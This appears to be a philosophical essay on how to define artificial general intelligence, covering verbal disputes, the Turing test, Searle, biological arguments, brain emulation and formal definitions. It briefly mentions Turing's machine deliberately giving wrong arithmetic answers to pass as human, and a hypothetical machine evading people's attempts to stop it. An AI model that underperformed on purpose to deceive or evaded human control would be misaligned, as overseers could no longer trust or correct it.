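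People in AI complain that once a machine can do something, people stop thinking it requires intelligence. They call this the AI effect. Scientific American reports that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks we redraw the borders of "real intelligence" whenever machines reach an ability that seemed uniquely human. People had treated chess as a stand-in for thinking, but it became much less important in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The magazine also says that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025 and barely made the news. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and decides which is which.

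Raising the standard for general intelligence is sometimes reasonable. Before Deep Blue, people could suppose that a machine would have to be good at thinking in general to play chess at the highest level. Deep Blue played at that level without being good at thinking in general, so chess turned out to be a poor test of general intelligence. Examiners have a similar reason to write a new exam when a student has memorised the answers to last year's.

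It also matters whether the same people have changed their minds. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) notes that some people think language models have passed the Turing test and so show signs of thinking, some think they have passed but aren't intelligent, and some deny that they have passed. Someone in the second group has raised their standard for intelligence only if they used to accept the test. Many philosophers rejected it decades before any machine could do well at it.

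The identity definition would end this process because no achievement could satisfy it. It is consistent, since its defenders won't have to revise it when the next model comes out, but only because it doesn't depend on what a model can do.

### Banning the disputed word

People who disagree about whether AGI is possible need a way to find out whether they disagree about anything besides the word. The philosopher David Chalmers offers one in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), which starts from a story that William James told in 1907. A man walks quickly around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, keeping it between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, since the squirrel always faces him. James thought that distinguishing these meanings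 left nothing to argue about.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. To test for this, we forbid them to use the word and ask them to find something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal. People who disagree about whether a man is a murderer will probably still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim, so their dispute was about more than the word. Chalmers allows an exception when the forbidden word expresses an idea so basic that there are no other words for it. In a language whose only moral word was "good", people who weren't allowed to say "good" couldn't state a moral disagreement. He thinks such cases are rare in English.

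Yudkowsky gives similar advice in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. Albert says that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. When they stop using the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, Barry says that nobody hears it, and each can accept what the other says. Yudkowsky notes in *Disputing Definitions* that they had agreed all along about nearly everything in the forest, though it didn't feel like agreement. Banning a word can also uncover a disagreement. He guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would say yes if you asked them whether we'll have artificial intelligence in thirty years. If they had to describe what they expect without using that phrase, their answers might be very different.

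Both tests help in assessing an exchange on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's essays. A post about the dangers of AI defined AGI as AI capable enough to threaten humanity's future if people misused it or it had the wrong goals. Elsewhere, its author described intelligence as complex problem solving that helps in achieving goals. A commenter objected that a system with goals of its own would need consciousness and intentions, which we have so far ascribed only to living things. A computer might therefore be intelligent in the author's sense and still not be AGI. The commenter added that some kinds of intelligence are impossible for computers and perhaps for all non-living matter. Another participant asked whether a computer could simulate those kinds of intelligence well enough to have the same practical capabilities.

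This was a good question because someone can answer it without deciding what "AGI" or "intelligence" means. We can avoid both words, along with "goal" and "intention", and ask whether a non-living machine could make a plan that people didn't want, carry it out and get round their attempts to stop it. If the commenter says yes, the commenter and the author agree about the danger and disagree only about whether to call the machine AGI. If the commenter says no, they disagree about what machines can do, and the commenter has to explain why a machine would need consciousness to trap people when a chess program doesn't need it to trap an opponent's queen.

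After the ban, they also still disagree about whether a machine could be conscious. This disagreement isn't merely verbal, and it may be one of the rare ones we can't state without the disputed word. It matters a great deal to whether it's wrong to switch the machine off. But the author wasn't asking about it, because people would want to stop a dangerous machine whether or not it felt anything.

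Chalmers's subscript gambit is a shortcut for disputes about what something is. It replaces the disputed word with a numbered term for each side's definition. Let AGI₁ be a human being built as a machine, and let AGI₂ be a machine that does cognitive work as well as people do. Someone who uses the identity definition says that AGI₁ is impossible, and most AI researchers would probably agree without concern. Those researchers say that AGI₂ is possible, and the identity definition gives no reason to doubt it. If the sceptic still doubts that AGI₂ is possible, the two sides can argue about that.

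Some disputes about words still matter. Chalmers mentions laws and contracts, where people may need to settle what a word covers before they know who has broken an agreement. The panel that has to verify OpenAI's announcement of AGI must decide what the term means, because Microsoft's rights depend on it. But the panel only has to settle the meaning for that agreement, and its decision won't change what the technology can do.

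### Seagulls, pigeons and submarines

Critics of the identity definition often compare intelligence with flight. The most detailed comparison, in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990), is set on a large Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals people know. Two philosophers there try to define flying. One suggests moving through the air, and the other throws a pebble into the sea to show that pebbles would then count as flying. They also reject staying up for a while, because clouds, smoke and balloons do that, and having wings and feathers, because penguins have both.

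In French's parable, philosophers give up on defining flight and invent the Seagull Test. They watch a real seagull on one radar screen and an inventor's machine on another, and run whatever experiments they like. If they can never tell which is which, they certify that the machine can fly. Jets, helicopters, bats and hummingbirds would fail, and perhaps so would seagulls from any other island. French concludes that it is a test for flight "as practiced by a Nordic seagull", and that the Turing test is likewise a test for intelligence as humans practise it.

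To show how much the Turing test depends on being human, French describes questions that rely on associations people pick up without noticing. An interrogator who has already polled other people could ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal. Most English speakers would dislike it, perhaps because it reminds them of "ugly" and "blob", but they might find "Flugly" a sweet name for a teddy bear. French thought that a machine would give itself away unless it had experienced the world as we have. He thought the same of a person exactly like us except for having eyes on their knees, because crawling and riding a bicycle would be so different for them. That person would be caught even though nobody thinks the position of our eyes is essential to intelligence.

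French was probably too confident about what machines would fail to do. French (2000) still held that the test was too hard for anything but a "physical, social and behavioural carbon copy of ourselves". Turney (2001) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a computer without a body could handle such questions, and described how. If GPT-4.5 has since passed an ordinary version of the test, then passing that version doesn't require being a copy of a human, although French's interrogator, with polls prepared in advance, would be much harder to fool. His point about the test doesn't depend on his prediction, because a very intelligent machine could still fail by having unusual opinions about cereal.

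The islanders are also more careful than people who use the identity definition. They treat passing the Seagull Test as proof that something flies, but say explicitly that failing it proves nothing. Someone who defines AGI as a human being makes the resemblance a requirement. This is like the islanders declaring that only seagulls can fly, so a helicopter overhead is not flying.

In a parody from the webcomic Dresden Codak, which Boing Boing (2010) recommended, bird scholars reason in this way. They define true flight as "powered, feathered locomotion through the air through the use of flapping wings" and dismiss artificial flight as a myth. The Boing Boing writer, a self-described sceptic about "real AI", enjoyed having to re-examine those doubts. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same point seriously in their AI textbook. They note that the Wright brothers and others succeeded once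 they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics, and that no aeronautics textbook defines the field's goal as building machines that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984), in *The threats to computing science*, complained that Turing had confused the field by looking for ways to settle whether machines can think, a question "about as relevant as" whether submarines can swim. English speakers don't usually say that submarines swim, but Russian speakers do, because Russian uses the same verb for swimming and sailing. The choice of verb doesn't change what a submarine can do. Putnam similarly thought that calling a robot conscious was a decision and not a discovery, but Dijkstra didn't think the decision was worth making.

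These comparisons have limits. Engineers agree about how wings produce lift, and anyone can see whether a machine has left the ground. The bird comparisons seem silly because we already know that feathers aren't essential to flight. We have no agreed account of intelligence that we could use to work out which human features are inessential to it. French suggested in his introduction that philosophers needed a theory of intelligence and not simply a test for it, and he wrote that the elements of such a theory were still as controversial as they had been in 1950. He thought that intelligence must rest on some network of unconscious associations, though not necessarily a human one.

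Engineers can also succeed at flight without reproducing everything birds do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that aeroplanes fly faster and further than birds, but still can't fly up from the ground and perch in a tall tree. He accepts that a machine with human-level intelligence may not need to work much like a human, but suggests that aircraft might benefit from being a little more like birds. This kind of limitation matters more for AGI, because an aeroplane that can't perch still flies, but a machine that lacks a large part of what people can do may not have *general* intelligence.

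Using the comparison with flight to prove that machines can be intelligent would also beg the question, because it assumes that intelligence is like flight, which anything can have if it performs in the right way. Nadia might wonder whether intelligence is more like being champagne, which depends on where the wine comes from. Still, the comparisons show that we can't settle this just by noticing that every familiar example of intelligence is human, since every familiar example of flight on the island was a seagull, even though other things can fly.

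### What a defender can reply

A defender can say that critics dismiss arguments about definitions too quickly. *Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory* (2011), an essay on LessWrong, argues that such arguments aren't always misguided, because words can be wrong. It cites the story that Plato's Academy defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes answered by producing a plucked chicken. If the philosophers could be wrong about "human", then AI researchers could be wrong about "general intelligence". Like the Academy, which counted legs and feathers, they may have counted skills that are easy to test and left out something that matters more.

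That could be true, but Diogenes had a counterexample, the chicken, and the defender needs one too. Ideally it would be a machine that passes every reasonable test of performance yet plainly lacks general intelligence. One candidate is the enormous look-up table that Maudlin mentioned, an idea from the philosopher Ned Block. It gives us a reason to care how a machine reaches its answers, but not to require that the machine be human.

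The defender might also say that a question-begging argument can be worth making. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002) reports a proposal by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen that this is so when the audience has reasons, independent of the conclusion, to accept the premises, is failing to use those reasons, and is rejecting the conclusion for bad reasons. For example, an investor who studied biology might know good evidence that intelligence needs a living body but have forgotten it in the excitement over a new chatbot. Telling him bluntly that only humans are generally intelligent might remind him of it. But this works only if the evidence exists and he already has it. Nadia has no such evidence, so the defender would still need to give it to her.

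A stronger reply is that humans are the only undisputed case of general intelligence, while people argue about dogs, dolphins and language models. So it makes sense to start from humans when we design tests, just as the islanders started from seagulls. It may even be some evidence that general intelligence depends on something biological, since every clear case so far has been alive. But this evidence is weak, because all these cases belong to one species and share the same ancestry. Every good chess player was also human until the twentieth century, and that turned out to be very weak evidence about whether a machine could play.

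The defender can finally complain that looser definitions make AGI too easy. If intelligence is the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, Landgrebe and Smith's worm has some of it. A company that can choose the tasks on which a machine has to match people can choose ones its machine already does well, and then announce that AGI has arrived. Some people now say that it has, and a sceptic can fairly ask whether they say so only because their definition is undemanding.

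This is a good objection to loose definitions, and the identity definition avoids the problem. A longer, harder list of tasks, chosen by people who don't profit from the result, would avoid it too. If a machine failed one of those tasks, we would learn of something it can't do, whereas we already know that it isn't human.

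## Are there independent reasons to think that intelligence needs human biology?

Nadia has seen no evidence that general intelligence depends on a living body, but some philosophers and biologists think there is some. If they are right, we could include "living" in the definition of AGI for the same reason that chemists identify water with H₂O, and the definition would no longer beg the question against her. Some of their arguments concern what a machine could do, while others concern understanding or consciousness, which a machine might lack even if it did everything that people do.

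### Searle's room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) discusses a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers can tell that he didn't eat it, even though the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could also answer questions of this kind, and some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the stories.

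Searle imagines himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese, a language he can't read. He follows rules in English for which symbols to hand out in response to which others, based only on their shapes. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

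He uses the room to support the second premise of an argument about intentionality, which is the way a belief or a wish is about something:

1. Brains cause intentionality.
2. Running a program is never enough by itself to produce it.
3. So brains don't produce it just by running a program.
4. Anything that produces it must have causal powers equal to a brain's.
5. So nobody can create it just by writing a program, and anyone who wants to build it must duplicate those powers.

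Researchers at Berkeley objected that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a system that includes the rules and his scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules, work outdoors and still not understand Chinese. He says these critics beg the question by insisting without argument that the system must understand. But he also assumes that if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing going on inside him does. It's hard to trust our intuitions about this case. If a language model uses 100 billion stored numbers to choose each word, a man doing one multiplication a second would need more than 3,000 years per word.

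Even if the argument works, it doesn't make AGI impossible. Searle thinks that machines can think, because we are machines. He thinks an artificial machine could too, if its nervous system were sufficiently like ours: "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects." He adds that a different chemistry might also work, perhaps in Martians, but that this is an empirical question, like whether anything could photosynthesise without chlorophyll. So on his view, a person whom chemists assembled from raw materials could think.

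Searle doesn't say which of the brain's powers matter for thinking. Some of its properties, such as its weight of about 1.4 kilograms, presumably don't. Until someone identifies the relevant powers, we can't say whether silicon has them. When critics predicted that engineers would one day build devices with the right powers, he objected only that this redefined strong AI, which had been a claim about programs.

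Searle also supposes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so the thought experiment can't show that machines will perform worse than people. He remarks that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. A comment under *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* counters that a simulated calculator really does add. Searle would say that the calculator doesn't understand its numerals, but an accountant can still use the total, just as we could use a valid proof printed by a simulated mathematician.

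### Consciousness and life

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) defends a more recent version of the idea that minds depend on biology. He argues that consciousness may depend on our being alive, so a computer wouldn't become conscious just by becoming more intelligent. He finds artificial consciousness more plausible in machines that are more like brains or living things.

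This is a thesis about consciousness, and Seth separates consciousness from intelligence by asking whether AI can be "not only intelligent, but also conscious". To conclude that a non-living machine can't be AGI, we would also have to assume that general intelligence requires consciousness. Blindsight provides a little evidence about whether it does. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and say they can't see objects in part of their visual field, yet they can often point to them when asked to guess. So some abilities that usually come with awareness can occur without it. But these patients rarely act on what they can't consciously see unless someone prompts them, which suggests that consciousness might matter for using information freely. Neither observation shows whether a machine could plan or reason without consciousness.

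Seth's thesis is also disputed. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers the view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but thinks most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and expresses doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. If both Seth's thesis and the extra premise were true, AGI would have to be alive, but it could be as different from humans as an octopus is.

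### Engine blocks and coconuts

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, make a claim about what machines can do, so if they're right, it matters even on a performance definition. They rely on the idea of an affordance, meaning something that an object or situation offers to an agent with goals. A step affords climbing, for instance. People often improvise by finding new affordances, as when someone stops a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a wax-soaked rag and duct tape. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

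1. General intelligence requires the ability to find and exploit new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance, or deduce each use from the others.
3. An algorithm can only derive what already follows from the categories and rules it starts with.
4. So no algorithm can find new uses in the way that organisms can.
5. So AGI is impossible as long as AI consists of algorithms.

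Their example for step 2 is an engine block. Besides driving a car, it can serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a rack for wine bottles, and you can crack a coconut on one of its corners. Knowing that it makes a good paperweight doesn't tell you that it can crack a coconut. They compare a program's possibilities to those of LEGO bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways, all fixed by the shape of the bricks. If a child also has sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can say in advance what the pieces will be.

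In *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference* (2023), a simulated agent learned about two tools that extended its reach in different directions. When it needed both kinds of reach to get a reward, it combined the tools into a compound tool. This was innovation of a sort, but the researchers had already built both kinds of reach into the agent's model of the world.

Step 2 seems right, at least in practice, but it doesn't follow that an algorithm can't find the uses. Nobody can list every English sentence, yet a short program can generate endlessly many of them. The argument therefore depends on step 3. A commenter on LessWrong, in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, wondered how it could apply to systems that learn, since their designers don't have to give them a list. Roli and colleagues had anticipated this question. They say that the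 designers of a learning system still choose its variables and the score it is trained to improve, so its categories are implicit from the beginning.

But evolution also fixed our input variables. Our eyes have a fixed set of light-sensitive cell types, and people didn't need to grow a new type to come up with the concepts of inflation and offside. If fixed inputs don't limit people to a fixed set of concepts, we need another reason to think they limit machines.

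A computer can carry out a process even when nobody can say in advance which details will matter to it. A mathematical result in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) illustrates this. The paper describes an endless row of hidden ones and zeros, with a rule that sometimes copies one of them to a display. To predict the display, you need to know the digits that the rule will copy. The rule runs all possible computer programs in rotation, one step at a time. It copies the 57th digit, for example, only if the 57th program stops when given its own number as input. A computer could carry out every step, but because of the halting problem, no algorithm can determine for every digit whether it will ever be copied.

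Palessandro is writing about physical systems and doesn't mention AGI, but the example shows that even when a process is wholly algorithmic, there can be no general method for identifying in advance which variables will matter. Roli and colleagues could fairly answer that every digit has a number from the start, so this is still a box of LEGO. The result also requires unlimited memory, since in a finite deterministic system an exhaustive search could settle what will matter. This second limit is also a problem for their argument, because if an organism and its surroundings form a finite deterministic system, someone could in principle list every way of describing them, and step 2 would only be a claim about what is practical.

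*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) suggests another answer, which is that a program that merely generates every possibility isn't intelligent, because it rejects nothing. On this view, open-ended intelligence has to commit to one path among many. This is a good objection to blind enumeration, but programs can also select, as a chess program does when it examines millions of positions and plays one move.

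Some of the disagreement is about what "novel" means. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) calls a system open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. An algorithm could meet that definition, and the paper predicts that combining such algorithms with large pretrained models will bring progress towards superhuman AI. Roli and colleagues think that surprising an observer isn't enough, because the observer may just be ignorant. In a paper on large language models in *Artificial intelligence*, Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026) again distinguish a system whose output we can't predict from one whose possibilities nobody could state beforehand.

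A test that organisms pass and algorithms fail would help. It would need to use broken equipment and odd materials that nobody had written about, because published examples, such as the 2022 paper's example of opening a coconut with an engine block, may be in a chatbot's training data. Roli and colleagues consider the objection that a sophisticated algorithm might be indistinguishable from a true agent, and they grant that their argument might then have no practical importance. They reply that their account of organisms explains more, including how living things repair themselves. That may be a good reason to prefer it in biology, but it doesn't show that an algorithm couldn't do a translator's job.

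Another reason they give for thinking that algorithms can't improvise is that algorithms don't want anything. An organism continually rebuilds itself from its own parts and will die if it stops, so food and danger matter to it. Nothing matters to a program, they say, so it can't tell which features of an engine block are relevant. They add that an algorithm's output depends entirely on its inputs, while an organism also acts from its own history. One reply in the LessWrong discussion is that this kind of history seems to be another name for memory, and language models have gigabytes of it. Memory isn't the same as caring about survival, but a robot that someone else has told to open coconuts already has a standard of relevance, which is whether the coconut opens.

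If the argument is sound, it rules out AGI that runs only on algorithms, but not all AGI, because Roli and colleagues suggest that engineers could build robots from living cells. It also doesn't require anything human, since they credit crows and chimpanzees with the ability to improvise and think that even bacteria must have it to a very limited degree. Jaeger (2023) concludes more cautiously, in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, that true AGI is extremely unlikely within the current algorithmic framework.

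### Does intelligence mean surviving?

In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (2021), Dan Bruiger argues that the definition of intelligence should include biology. He observes that people formed the idea of intelligence by comparing humans with each other and later with animals. He thinks that if we detach the idea from that origin, we have no consistent basis for saying what counts as intelligent. He proposes that intelligence, in biological terms, is the ability to survive, and he accepts that this makes all living things intelligent by definition.

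The history is right, but an idea's origin doesn't determine what it applies to. People once measured length in feet and forearms, but we can use the same concept to measure a planet. Defining intelligence by survival also conflicts with how we usually use the word. We don't usually call bacteria intelligent, though they have survived for billions of years, and we consider Kasparov's chess intelligent even though it didn't obviously help him survive.

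Bruiger is more persuasive about goals. A thermostat or a guided missile serves its maker's goals, whereas an animal pursues its own because it depends on its environment to stay alive. (Long defended Ziff's view about feelings in a similar way.) Bruiger concludes that unless a machine is an artificial organism, its intelligence belongs to whoever made it. But Deep Blue's engineers, who wanted it to beat Kasparov, couldn't have beaten him themselves, so it's odd to say that the ability to win was theirs.

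His biological standard also extends well beyond humans. He expects an alien's intelligence might not resemble ours, and he allows that an AI could become truly autonomous if some form of selection produced it. He doubts this is feasible, partly because selecting robots as nature selects animals would mean destroying generations of them. He also thinks it would be unwise, since such a machine would have a will of its own, and he would rather people built powerful tools. If he's right, an AI with its own goals would have to be a kind of organism, but a tool without such goals might still do a doctor's job.

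### The same ability in different materials

The main philosophical argument that intelligence doesn't need human biology is multiple realisability, the thesis that one mental capacity can occur in different physical materials. Putnam argued for it in 1967. If pain were identical to one kind of brain state, he reasoned, then every creature that can feel pain, including mammals, reptiles and molluscs, would have to be capable of that same physical state. He thought this unlikely. It would be even more unlikely for hunger, which an octopus presumably shares with us despite having a very different brain.

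Jerry Fodor generalised the point in 1974 with the example of money. People can pay with coins, banknotes, cheques or strings of shells, and economists can state laws about payment even though these things have nothing interesting in common physically. In the same way, a psychologist might state laws about memory or planning that hold for physically different creatures. But something that can be made of many materials can't necessarily be made of any material. A bridge can be built from wood, stone or steel, but not from loose sand. So Fodor's argument gives us no reason to insist that intelligence needs neurons, but it doesn't show that intelligence can be built from silicon.

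Animals provide some evidence that intelligence doesn't need human biology. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago, and birds don't have the six-layered cortex that people often associate with human intelligence. In a 2010 experiment that Roli and colleagues cite, New Caledonian crows pulled up a string to get a short stick, used it to fetch a longer one, and used the longer one to reach food. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived even earlier, more than 500 million years ago, and most of an octopus's roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms. Yet octopuses can open jars, and some carry coconut shells around to hide in.

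Crows and octopuses can solve problems with tools, so doing that doesn't require a human brain, or even a mammal's. However, they can do only some of what people do, and they all do it with neurons. Their abilities are evidence against the idea that intelligence needs *human* biology, but they don't show whether it needs biology at all.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that multiple realisability is as common as philosophers have assumed. Shapiro's example is a pair of corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium. They differ in material but pull corks in the same way, so he doesn't count them as two ways of being a corkscrew. A waiter's corkscrew and one with two levers are a better example of multiple realisability, because they work differently. Polger and Shapiro think that many supposed examples from neuroscience are more like the steel and aluminium pair. When researchers rerouted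 signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, the ferrets could still see to some extent. But that part of the brain had developed some of the structure of visual cortex, so it may have worked in much the same way as visual cortex normally does.

Crows may be a similar case. In 2020 neuroscientists found that the bird forebrain is wired more like the mammalian cortex than its appearance suggests. If every intelligent animal turned out to use the same kinds of circuit, that would be some evidence that intelligence depends on those circuits, though other kinds may not have been available to evolution. But Polger and Shapiro don't claim that multiple realisation is impossible, and a copy of the circuits in another material might differ from the brain only as the aluminium corkscrew differs from the steel one.

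A performance definition of AGI doesn't depend on multiple realisability. Deep Blue would still have beaten Kasparov even if all his mental states during the match could only occur in neurons.

### Copying a brain

Multiple realisability matters more if AGI has to be an emulation of a brain. Researchers have made some progress towards emulating brains, starting with very small animals. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the worm in Landgrebe and Smith's example. In 2024 the FlyWire project published one for an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A team led by Philip Shiu turned that diagram into a simple computer model, switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, and correctly predicted many of the neurons that take part in feeding.

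Mammal brains are much harder to map and simulate. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Later that year, a team from the Allen Institute and Japanese institutions used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections. The simulation modelled a typical mouse cortex using data from many animals, and was not a copy of any one mouse's. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

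Another difficulty, besides size, is that a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but doesn't fully show how strongly they affect each other, how chemicals in the brain alter their activity or how the connections change as the animal learns. Nearly forty years after the worm's diagram appeared, researchers still hadn't produced a simulation that did everything the worm does. Landgrebe and Smith could cite this to support their view that nobody will ever obtain an adequate model of a brain. It is a reason not to expect a human emulation soon, but it doesn't prove that one is impossible. Researchers have also made progress on the fly without having to redefine "fly".

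A living duplicate of a human is further away still. In 2010 Craig Venter's team made a complete bacterial genome from chemicals, but they had to put it into an existing cell to make it work. They had no general procedure for building the rest of the cell from raw materials, let alone a person. The obstacle is again that we don't know how to do it, since no known law of nature forbids putting the same atoms in the same arrangement.

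If someone emulated Maria's brain on a computer, Searle would deny that running the program was enough to make the computer understand anything, and Seth would doubt that the emulation was conscious. Even if both were right, the emulation might still be able to do Maria's job.

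## How do researchers define general intelligence so that it can be tested?

An employer could test whether an emulation of Maria can do her job by giving it her work for a month. Researchers have looked for definitions of general intelligence that can be tested in a similar way. Most of these definitions compare the system with people, but none of the best-known ones requires the system to be human.

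### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began by asking whether machines can think. He thought it would be absurd to answer from the way people normally use the words "machine" and "think", because that would turn the question into something like an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game.

Turing based his test on a game in which a man and a woman sit in a separate room and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, a judge simply has to tell a machine from a person.

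The players type their answers so that physical abilities don't affect the result. Turing didn't want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can still ask about almost anything, including poetry, chess and arithmetic. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks a player to add 34,957 and 70,764. The player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Turing later explains that a machine would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

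So a machine does better at the game by seeming human, even when this makes its answers worse. Turing raised this difficulty himself, noting that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called the objection very strong, and replied only that it needn't trouble us if some machine can play the game well. On this view, passing is good evidence that a machine thinks, but a machine that fails may still be able to think, as with flight in French's Seagull Test.

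Turing also had to decide what counts as a machine. He wanted to allow every engineering technique but exclude "men born in the usual manner". He considered requiring all the engineers to be of one sex, but noticed that someone might one day grow a whole person from a single skin cell. He thought this would be a great feat of biology, but that we wouldn't call it building a thinking machine. He therefore allowed only digital computers. This restriction excluded humans but left open whether machines could think, whereas the identity definition excludes machines by restricting what counts as intelligence.

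Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. These figures give the game a pass mark, but neither the 70% threshold nor the five-minute limit follows from the idea of thinking.

### What has to resemble a human?

Turing's game compares machines with people by their conversation, but a definition could compare them in other respects. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, focuses mainly on working definitions, which give a research team something to aim for. He judges them by four requirements the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out for defining "probability". A good definition stays close to common usage, draws a sharp boundary, leads to fruitful research and is simple.

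The identity definition does well on two of these criteria, simplicity and a fairly sharp boundary, but badly on common usage. People talk sensibly about intelligence in animals and in possible aliens, so Wang rules out any definition on which "non-human intelligence becomes impossible by definition". He also rules out definitions that an ordinary human would fail, and ones so loose that a list-sorting program would pass. The identity definition also does badly on fruitfulness, because it gives engineers nothing to work towards except making a person.

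Wang describes a human H and a computer C by what they perceive (P), the internal states they go through (S) and what they do (A). Each kind of definition specifies in what respect C has to resemble H. The sign ≈ means "is similar to", and the tests in the last column are examples.

| Type | What must be similar | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Percepts, internal states and actions: P_C ≈ P_H, S_C ≈ S_H, A_C ≈ A_H | Compare a model with a brain |
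| Behaviour | Percepts and actions: P_C ≈ P_H, A_C ≈ A_H | Turing's game |
| Capability | The solutions to particular problems | Play chess against a champion |
| Function | The way a system gets from a problem to a solution, in planning, learning and so on: f_C ≈ f_H | Check a list of abilities one by one |
| Principle | The way a system gets from all its experience to all its behaviour: F_C ≈ F_H | Measure how well it adapts to unfamiliar situations |

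Suppose we want to compare a machine with a doctor. A structural definition requires the machine to go through states like those of the doctor's brain when it looks at an X-ray. A behavioural definition requires it to talk like a doctor, perhaps with the same hesitations. A definition based on capability requires only the right diagnosis. One based on function requires a general ability to reason from symptoms to causes. A machine could satisfy a definition based on principle without knowing any medicine, because its experience might have been different from a doctor's.

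The identity definition doesn't fit into this table because it requires C to be a human, while all five types only require C to be similar to H in some respect. Even the structural type compares states rather than tissue, so a silicon emulation of a brain could satisfy it. Only the version of the identity definition that accepts exact emulations belongs in the first row.

Wang finds even the structural type too centred on humans. He points out that someone who confuses "to fly" with "to fly as a bird" will throw away good designs. He thinks that if only an exact copy of the brain's workings could produce intelligence, we should call the project brain modelling instead of AI.

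Wang doesn't think the five types lead to the same result. A perfect model of a brain might not behave like a person, for instance, because behaviour also depends on a body and a history. He prefers to define intelligence by a principle, which he gives as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A sorting program lacks this kind of intelligence because it already has everything it needs for its one task. Many researchers doubt that a single principle could explain something as varied as intelligence. Wang accepts that most of them won't be convinced until someone builds a system on such a principle and people widely agree that it is intelligent.

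### A score across every environment

The most ambitious definition based on a principle is a formula from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions from psychologists and summed up what these shared in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The sentence leaves out specific abilities such as planning or abstract reasoning, which Legg and Hutter regard as things that help an agent succeed. They allow that other abilities might help too, including some that humans lack.

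To make the sentence precise, they imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

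The formula for the intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ^π

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. It could describe a program or a person pressing keys.
- μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
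- V_μ^π is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
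- Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards from all the environments, and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the total.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A narrow agent that scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0 in them gets 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0/32 = 0.25. A broad agent that scores 0.7 in each gets 0.7 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.284. The broad agent has the higher total even though it does worse in the simplest environment.

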